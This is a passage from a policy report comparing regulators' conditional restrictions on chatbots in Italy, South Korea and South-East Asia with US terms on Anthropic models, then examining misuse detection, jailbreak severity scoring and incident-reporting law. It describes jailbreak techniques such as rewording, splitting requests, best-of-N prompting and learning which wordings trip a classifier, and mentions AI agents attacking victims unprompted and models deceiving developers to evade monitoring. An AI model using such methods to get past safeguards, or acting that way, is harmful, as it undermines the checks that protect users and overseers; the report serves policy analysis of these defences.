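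On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision, including both penalties, because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it issued it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a single establishment in the EU deals mainly with the authority of that country. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought its charges, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin-regulated subsidiary as that establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by then, such as the failed campaign, but the judge held that any case still open on that date should have gone to Ireland.

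The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not examine the other nine, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the condition. OpenAI had not asked the court to annul the 2023 conditions either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The judge also noted that national authorities keep the power to take urgent provisional measures, so another emergency order like the one of March 2023 remains possible. However, punishing a company for breaking the resulting terms is harder if it has since come under a different lead regulator.

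### South Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), found that over the following month the company sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data included what people typed into the chatbot. One recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses* (2025) adds that users could not opt out of having their data used for training.

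It is less clear who imposed the restriction. CADE's *Privacy violations* (2025) reports both that the PIPC suspended downloads in February and that DeepSeek halted them voluntarily. Lee's *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (2025) calls the suspension self-imposed. DeepSeek most likely stopped because it was under investigation. That would make the suspension more like OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request than like the Italian order. People who already had the app could presumably keep using it, since the pause applied to new downloads and DeepSeek kept sending prompts to Volcano Engine until 10 April.

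The PIPC announced its terms on 24 April. It issued a "corrective recommendation" that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had transferred and publish a privacy policy in Korean. It also advised DeepSeek to delete data collected from minors, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The PIPC also wanted DeepSeek to appoint an agent in South Korea, according to GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices* (2025). By then DeepSeek had added age checks and fixed several security flaws.

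Downloads resumed on 28 April, four days after the announcement. Lee reports that DeepSeek had formally accepted the recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. DeepSeek published its Korean-language policy on 28 April. A Korean regulator can confirm that publication much more easily than the deletion of prompts held by another company in China.

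The PIPC evidently considered the outcome a success. In November 2025 it presented its findings, including the voluntary suspension and corrective steps, in the final round of a competition for good public administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025).

### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

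The Grok cases began when users of the social network X got the chatbot to generate sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that the authorities presented these restrictions as conditional and corrective.

Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation on private online services, according to Indonesia Window's *Indonesian government suspends access to Grok App*. The regulation gives the government broad power to restrict platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content. The ministry summoned X and demanded concrete technical measures against further misuse, the state news agency ANTARA reported.

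X Corp replied with a letter to the minister listing stronger technical protection, limits on some features, tighter enforcement of its own rules, and procedures for responding to incidents. The ministry announced at the end of January that it was restoring access conditionally. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, said that the ministry would verify X's measures, keep testing them and cut off access again if violations continued, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. Indonesia therefore announced stronger checks than Italy or South Korea had, but it did not publish the letter's detailed terms or the standard X had to meet in the tests.

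On 11 January, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) ordered internet providers to block Grok until effective safeguards were in place, particularly for content involving women and children. It had first sent notices to X Corp and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective safeguards against content that might break the country's communications law. X's answers relied mainly on users reporting bad images, which the MCMC found inadequate because it did not address risks in the tool's "design and operation", according to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026).

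The MCMC sent further guidance on 16 January, requiring comprehensive content moderation and security mechanisms. The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, met X's representatives on 21 January. The next day he told Parliament, citing confirmation from X, that users could no longer make Grok produce sexually explicit images, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026).

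The MCMC lifted the block the next day, also citing X's confirmation and promising continuous monitoring. It did not name the new measures in its announcement, which Bernama published in *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator had also appointed lawyers to begin legal proceedings, according to Channels Television (2026), but did not explain what these would involve.

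The Philippines was the most open about bargaining. Its technology department blocked Grok under the Cybercrime Prevention Act after a technical assessment by several agencies. Gadget Pilipinas' *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges* quotes Henry Aguda, the technology secretary, telling xAI that "if you protect the Philippines, we’ll unblock that". He also offered to serve as a reference for the company in other countries.

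Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026) reports that by 19 January the department considered the issue resolved, though it had not described the fixes and officials still had to meet xAI to finalise matters. The government lifted the block two days later. Mitra's *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* (2026) reports that xAI had agreed to remove the image-manipulation features that enabled deepfakes and to exclude all pornographic content.

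The measures the department described on 23 January were milder than removing the feature. They included stricter moderation and "tighter limits on prompts involving real individuals", according to Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in PHL after safety fixes* (2026). Either xAI's promise had narrowed or officials had described it loosely at first, and outsiders can't tell which without a published text.

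The effect of the blocks is also uncertain. X announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images, two days before the Philippine block began. By then it was under pressure from several governments. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), had opened a formal investigation on 12 January and continued it after welcoming X's announcement. The EU opened its own on 26 January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The blocks may have sped up X's response, but X was probably already making some of the changes it promised in Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur and Manila.

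### How these terms differ from the American ones

| Case | Restricted | Concern | Terms made public | Stated basis for relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | 30 March to 28 April 2023 | Privacy | Nine conditions with dates | OpenAI's report on the first seven |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | February to 28 April 2025 | Privacy | Itemised recommendations | DeepSeek's acceptance |
| Indonesia, Grok | 10 January to about 1 February 2026 | Sexual deepfakes | Outline of X's written commitments | X's letter, with testing to follow |
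| Malaysia, Grok | 11 to 23 January 2026 | Sexual deepfakes | "Effective safeguards" | X's confirmation |
| Philippines, Grok | 16 to 21 January 2026 | Sexual deepfakes | Outline of xAI's promises | xAI's commitments |
| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | National security | Three general commitments | Official review of diversion risks |

All five foreign cases concerned privacy or illegal content, whereas Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. The distinction is slightly less clear in South Korea, where part of the concern was that users' data had gone to China. But the PIPC was protecting the data and did not object to what DeepSeek's model could do.

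The foreign regulators were mostly telling companies to obey laws that already applied to them, so the companies would have had much the same duties without a block. Anthropic's promise to work with the government on future releases went beyond any existing legal duty of that kind in the United States. The nearest Italian equivalent is the information campaign, since the GDPR does not expressly require a company to inform the public through television. It was also the condition that OpenAI and the Garante disagreed over.

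Few governments set precise terms. Only Italy's Garante published a complete list of conditions with a date for each. The PIPC itemised its demands, but the three South-East Asian governments described theirs about as generally as Lutnick did. Italy also told OpenAI how to appeal to a court and by when, while the American letter gave Anthropic no right of appeal.

The United States arguably did better than most at checking compliance before lifting restrictions, since both Anthropic and Lutnick say officials examined Fable 5 before the controls ended. Malaysia relied on what X told it, and South Korea let downloads resume once DeepSeek had accepted the terms. A light check was enough for Italy because most of its conditions produced something visible on a website, but a safeguard against hacking or deepfakes needs testing by people trying to defeat it.

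The American duty to fix security risks has a clear counterpart in the Grok cases, where governments wanted X to prevent misuse through the tool's design. The American conditions also include a duty to report malicious activity, but none of the published terms in the five cases required a company to keep telling the government about misuse by its users. X promised Indonesia that it would have procedures for responding to incidents, and OpenAI's reports to the Garante concerned its own compliance.

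None of the published terms required consultation on future models either. The Garante came closest by demanding a say in the campaign's content and a plan for age verification, but neither let it see unreleased technology. Its conditions could still affect later models, because they applied to the ChatGPT service and to OpenAI's use of data for training, whichever model OpenAI was running. A privacy or content regulator can usually wait for a service to launch and order changes if it breaks the law. Officials who fear that a model will help a foreign intelligence service have more reason to want to see it before release, because the harm may be irreversible.

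## Detecting misuse

Lutnick did not explain how Anthropic should "proactively detect and address security risks". The best guide to what this duty involves is developers' existing practice. They monitor models for misuse and look for weaknesses in the safeguards so they can fix them before attackers exploit them. Every safeguard sometimes fails, so developers combine several, an approach Anthropic calls "defense in depth".

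### The layers of defence

Developers begin by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as writing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). A user can sometimes get round this training by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Refusal also doesn't reliably improve from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September versions, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to one-off harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

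Safety classifiers check what goes into the model and what comes out. Fable 5's safeguards work in two stages, according to SC Media. One stage screens the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for signs of misuse, and the other uses a separate classifier. Anthropic trained its classifiers on attacks that its automated testers generated and on conversations that broke its rules on hacking.

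At launch the classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a stronger model's answers). Hacking is particularly hard to police because attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers aimed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
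| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow |

A penetration test is a break-in that the system's owner has authorised. Running the same commands without permission is usually a crime, and a classifier often can't tell from the text whether anyone gave permission. Anthropic therefore blocked such requests in Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit them to people it knew to be legitimate. The hacking classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics they leave out. Anthropic's promise to report "any malicious activity" covers much more than these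 classifiers look for.

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The fallback makes false alarms less harmful, since a student with an innocent chemistry question still gets a competent answer, so the developer can flag more requests. But attackers can also learn from the notice which wordings set off the classifier.

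Anthropic announced that it would, without telling users, weaken Fable 5's answers to some requests about building frontier AI, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It reversed this within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi. Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less information for getting around it, but honest users can't know when they are getting a worse answer.

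Some attacks look harmless when each request is examined separately. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. Spies may divide a campaign among many sessions and accounts. To find these patterns, a developer has to store requests and analyse many of them together.

Since 9 June Anthropic has by default kept all prompts and answers on Mythos-class models for at least 30 days. It then deletes them unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff cannot normally read the data. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in some cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The 30-day period is more useful for detecting a short burst of attacks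 than a slow campaign. If an attacker spread the work over three months, Anthropic would have only part of the record at any one time, unless its systems had already flagged some of the earlier activity.

Outsiders can find weaknesses the developer has missed, as Amazon did in June. When the export controls ended, Anthropic opened a programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

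A developer can also close the account of someone who breaks its rules, which works best against people who can't easily open another. Distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, so losing one probably matters little to them. Other misuse comes through an honest business's account, using stolen login details, and closing that account mostly harms the business.

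Sometimes the developer can block a method of misuse instead of detecting it. Distillers had extracted Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the transcript of that reasoning. In September, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this.

### The safety margin

A classifier needs a cutoff between clearly harmless and clearly dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately sets the cutoff toward the harmless end, so the classifier also blocks a band of requests that are probably fine, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model, which meant blocking more harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

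The margin also affects how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak. In a minor jailbreak, the user gets past the classifier but reaches only behaviour inside the margin, such as finding a flaw that ordinary tools already detect. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing working exploits for one type of flaw, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. On 30 June Anthropic classified all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5, including Amazon's, as minor.

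Launch tests partly supported Anthropic's confidence in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported that the model complied with none of the harmful cyberattack requests sent by one outside partner, either when asked plainly or when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But each test was a single request, and Anthropic had the best chance to prepare for public techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

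James Wilson of the security outlet Risky Business argued that Anthropic's whole release strategy depends on the guardrails working (Uren, 2026, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*).

Anthropic doesn't claim that its safeguards will always hold. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), it tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. The hope is that a slow, expensive attack can be detected before anyone uses it at scale. That seems a reasonable plan against ordinary criminals, but it is less reassuring against a foreign intelligence service, the kind of user Lutnick named in his order, because it can afford an expensive jailbreak.

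### What the 99% figure measures

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

This figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to stop. It does not measure the share of all jailbreaks that fail or the share of all harmful requests that Fable 5 blocks, and a new technique could work much better. In its announcement, Anthropic did not report how many attempts the figure is based on, or whether testers adapted the technique to get round the new classifier, as a real attacker would.

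Repeated attempts make it more likely that one gets through. If, for illustration, each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an analysis of stored traffic should detect a hundred similar prompts in a row.

Anthropic reports that CAISI viewed the safeguards favourably, which is a broader judgement than the 99% figure and in some ways more useful. But Anthropic gave no details of the tests, so outsiders can't tell how long the researchers spent on them or what they would have counted as a failure.

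The 99% figure also leaves out false alarms, which the new classifier made more common. Suppose, hypothetically, that users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 benign ones, so only about 1 in 1,000 flags would be correct.

Harmful requests are so rare in this example that most flags are wrong, even though the classifier is quite accurate. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to about 1 in 100. Catching every harmful request would barely change that share.

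A flag of this quality is good enough for sending a request to a weaker model, since a mistake there does little harm. Before closing an account or reporting a customer to the government, a developer needs much stronger evidence, such as a pattern over many requests or a person's review of the conversation.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic has proposed four criteria for the jailbreak scale that it is drafting with its Glasswing partners.

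| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker public models can do the same | It significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many offensive tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
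| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft with a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. Its four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they cannot lower it. This limits a developer's ability to understate a problem in its own model, though someone still has to choose the initial scores.

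Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

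If weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic says, the Amazon finding would presumably also score zero for capability gain. The draft therefore adopts Anthropic's side of the June dispute. It applies what Hoefer calls an incremental-risk test, under which Sacks's worry about the holes in Fable 5's safeguards would hardly count. Breadth and ease of use might capture some of that worry, but reviewers don't consider those criteria if the capability gain is zero. Officials could reasonably want a separate score for how much of a safeguard the jailbreak defeats, regardless of what the attacker did with it.

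The framework could still make the duty to "address" risks more specific. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. It set no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks in its June proposal, and it describes the fuller version as an early draft.

By September Anthropic was using the scale's terms in its own reports. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1 after internal tests, external tests by two organisations and automated testing by the security company Gray Swan. Critical is the top level, so this finding does not rule out a jailbreak at the next level down, which the draft labels "high".

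### Complaints about false alarms

The safety margin affected security professionals almost immediately. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic classifies incident response as a benign use. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

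Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, said at launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer unnecessary fallbacks over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, was the first large revision. Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards. The new model's biology safeguards flagged 85% fewer benign questions about medicine and elementary biology than at Fable 5's launch. Research questions in the life sciences still went to weaker models.

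Hacking interventions fell partly because Anthropic began to let everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It continued to redirect penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs. Finding vulnerabilities had been the main behaviour in Amazon's report. Less than three months after the government restricted Fable 5 over that report, users could do much of what Amazon's researchers had done without needing a jailbreak.

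The day after the release, Lutnick said Anthropic had done what the government asked. He may not have had this change in mind, but it evidently did not lead him to withdraw his approval in public. This suggests that Anthropic can meet its duty to address security risks without keeping every restriction it had in June.

Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking, but still reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Both are possible if the classifiers have become more accurate. The classifiers were still more likely to block a request than the safeguards on Opus 5, a less restricted model.

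Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If this cut in cybersecurity blocks compounds with the earlier one, Fable 5.2 blocks about a sixth as many cybersecurity requests as Fable 5 did. This is a rough estimate because Anthropic measured the two cuts on different sets of products.

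Fewer blocks help honest users but don't show whether the classifiers now miss more attacks. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. That claim matters more for security than the 55% figure, but Pogorelec's report doesn't quantify it.

Vetting users is another way to avoid the false alarms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes. The company then has to judge who the user is, which may be easier than judging the purpose of each request.

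### Complaints about privacy

The 30-day rule changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but it mattered to businesses that had negotiated zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no copy of their prompts or the answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that using a Mythos-class model voided such an agreement for traffic to that model, with no way to opt out. This matters for banks, law firms and drug companies, which often handle material that only certain people may see.

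Anthropic replied that it uses the stored data only for safety and does not train models on it. That did not satisfy many regulated businesses, so Anthropic developed a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, but their warnings can go straight to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The Stack reported that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

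Sending warnings only to the customer answers the privacy complaint well, but it makes the customer responsible for part of the detection work. A customer has good reason to act against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, but if the customer itself is misusing the model, the warning reaches only the people responsible. Anthropic may also learn less about misuse that it could pass on to the government.

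Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models for their own internal business with zero data retention. For these customers, Anthropic has temporarily given up a safeguard it considered necessary in June. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers and the company's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and that Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. But without retained data, an attack that shows up only across many requests would be harder to find.

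### What the general laws require

Neither California nor New York expressly requires developers to monitor their users for misuse. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer by requiring signatories to monitor their models after release, but it lets them choose their methods.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on a safety framework that each large frontier developer must publish. In it, the developer must describe how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, uses outside parties to check them, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The law does not require classifiers, data retention or any other specific safeguard for users' requests.

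SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that includes user monitoring in its framework has a legal duty to carry it out, though no express rule requires developers to include it. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its obligations under both SB 53 and the EU Code, so any monitoring it describes there could be binding in California.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That could cover a misleading success rate for a classifier, if the classifier was supposed to prevent catastrophic harm.

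New York's RAISE Act will require a very similar framework from large frontier developers starting 1 January 2027. Both states' laws focus on catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply while paying little attention to ordinary fraud or small-scale hacking. Anthropic's promise to Lutnick isn't limited to catastrophic risks, but it has no published framework that anyone could use to check compliance.

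The states' incident-reporting requirements give developers only a weak reason to look for incidents, because a developer that looks less carefully will find less to report.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to use safeguards that withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking. Its examples include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users, all of which Anthropic uses.

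Signatories also commit to gathering information after a model's release about whether its risks remain acceptable. The Code's suggested methods include rewards for reporting flaws, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs, and records of breaches of the developer's usage rules. Signatories therefore have to monitor in some way, but not necessarily by storing or reading every user's conversations.

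A practical reason to leave the method open is that these laws can also cover developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download and run. These developers can't block requests, close accounts or see what people type into their own copies. Before release, they can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that by training their copies further.

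## Reporting incidents and malicious activity

Lutnick's letter requires Anthropic to inform the US government of "any malicious activity", but sets no minimum level of harm or deadline and names no recipient. DW's and Spencer Fane's accounts of the letter add no detail. Anthropic could plausibly report to the Commerce Department, the FBI or CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Lutnick did not specify a format, so a phone call might be enough, or officials might expect chat logs. He also did not state whether officials must keep the reports confidential or whether Anthropic should name the customer involved.

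It is also unclear whose activity counts as malicious. A criminal's use of Fable 5 obviously does, and an outsider's attempt to steal the model probably does. But in several of the worst hacks of 2026, the attacker was an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and nobody had told it to attack its victim. Because "malicious" normally implies intent, Anthropic could argue that a break-in by its own model during a test is not malicious activity, although its duty to address security risks would presumably still apply.

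### Anthropic's promises and the clearinghouse

Anthropic's published commitments were somewhat more specific. It promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of both significant misuse and significant jailbreaks. Including jailbreaks goes beyond Lutnick's wording in one respect, because a researcher who finds a jailbreak and reports it in good faith has not acted maliciously.

Anthropic also promised to join a new vulnerability clearinghouse. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse is to coordinate searches for software flaws,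 confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. Companies take part voluntarily.

The clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, not the misuse of AI models. If Mythos 5 finds a flaw in a widely used database program, Anthropic can report it to the clearinghouse. If a criminal uses Fable 5 to break into a company through that flaw, the order gives the clearinghouse no obvious role beyond getting the flaw patched. The officials named in section 2(d) also don't include anyone from the Commerce Department, so Anthropic can't assume that what it tells the clearinghouse will reach Lutnick.

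### Sharing, reporting and response

These promises mix activities that specialists usually keep separate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, distinguishes between them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, meant to help everyone prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has happened. It goes one way, usually from company to regulator, and has a deadline. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

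A developer shares information when it warns competitors about a new jailbreak, and reports an incident when it notifies California that the jailbreak has led to deaths. Closing the attacker's account and helping the victim are part of the response.

Anthropic's promise to show officials its threat intelligence before publication is information sharing. Lutnick's wording, "any malicious activity", resembles an incident reporting requirement, but it lacks a designated authority, a definition of a qualifying incident and a time limit. The difference between sharing and reporting matters because companies share more freely when a tip has no legal consequences. The slides warn against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exchange information on weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Forum has no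 part in mandatory reporting.

### What the statutes require

| Regime | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter | "Any malicious activity" | Anthropic | US government, no agency named | No deadline | No terms on publication |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another suitable authority in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
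| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same four types of incident as California | Every frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | No routine publication |

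SB 53, in the text at AGORA, recognises four types of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

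Every category except deception, which covers a warning sign, requires that someone has already been harmed. The California legislature narrowed several of the bill's definitions to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

According to the codified section at Counsel Stack, an incident report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model before any incident, if its developer has assessed the danger.

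The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's four categories of incident but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A New York developer therefore can't extend the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If a New York developer reports under a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent, it must still send the state a copy at the same time, which California does not require.

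An earlier version of New York's law defined incidents much more broadly, covering events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). New York gave up most of that early warning when it adopted California's categories.

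Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois closely follows both states' definitions. The Illinois bill set a 72-hour deadline for reports to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death or one serious injury is enough, and the model's contribution can be indirect.

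The Act only requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns this into deadlines for companies that sign it:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Initial report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
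| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Companies must report an incident if a link to their model is reasonably likely. The Code gives them longer to report a death than a hack, probably because a hack can spread in the meantime, while a chatbot's part in a death can take time to establish. Companies must send updates on unresolved cases at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving them. The final report must analyse the root cause and describe any related patterns, including data on near misses (situations that could have become serious incidents but did not).

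The cybersecurity deadline is hard to reconcile with the Act, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the results listed in Article 3 and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority. A company could argue that it doesn't have to report a hack that caused no further harm. That argument is weak if the hackers reached personal data, because EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right.

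In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). Its longer draft guidance from that September covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

The US federal government has no equivalent that applies to every developer. In August the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for unreleased models. It included no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*,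 so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a confidential process instead.

### The Hugging Face breach

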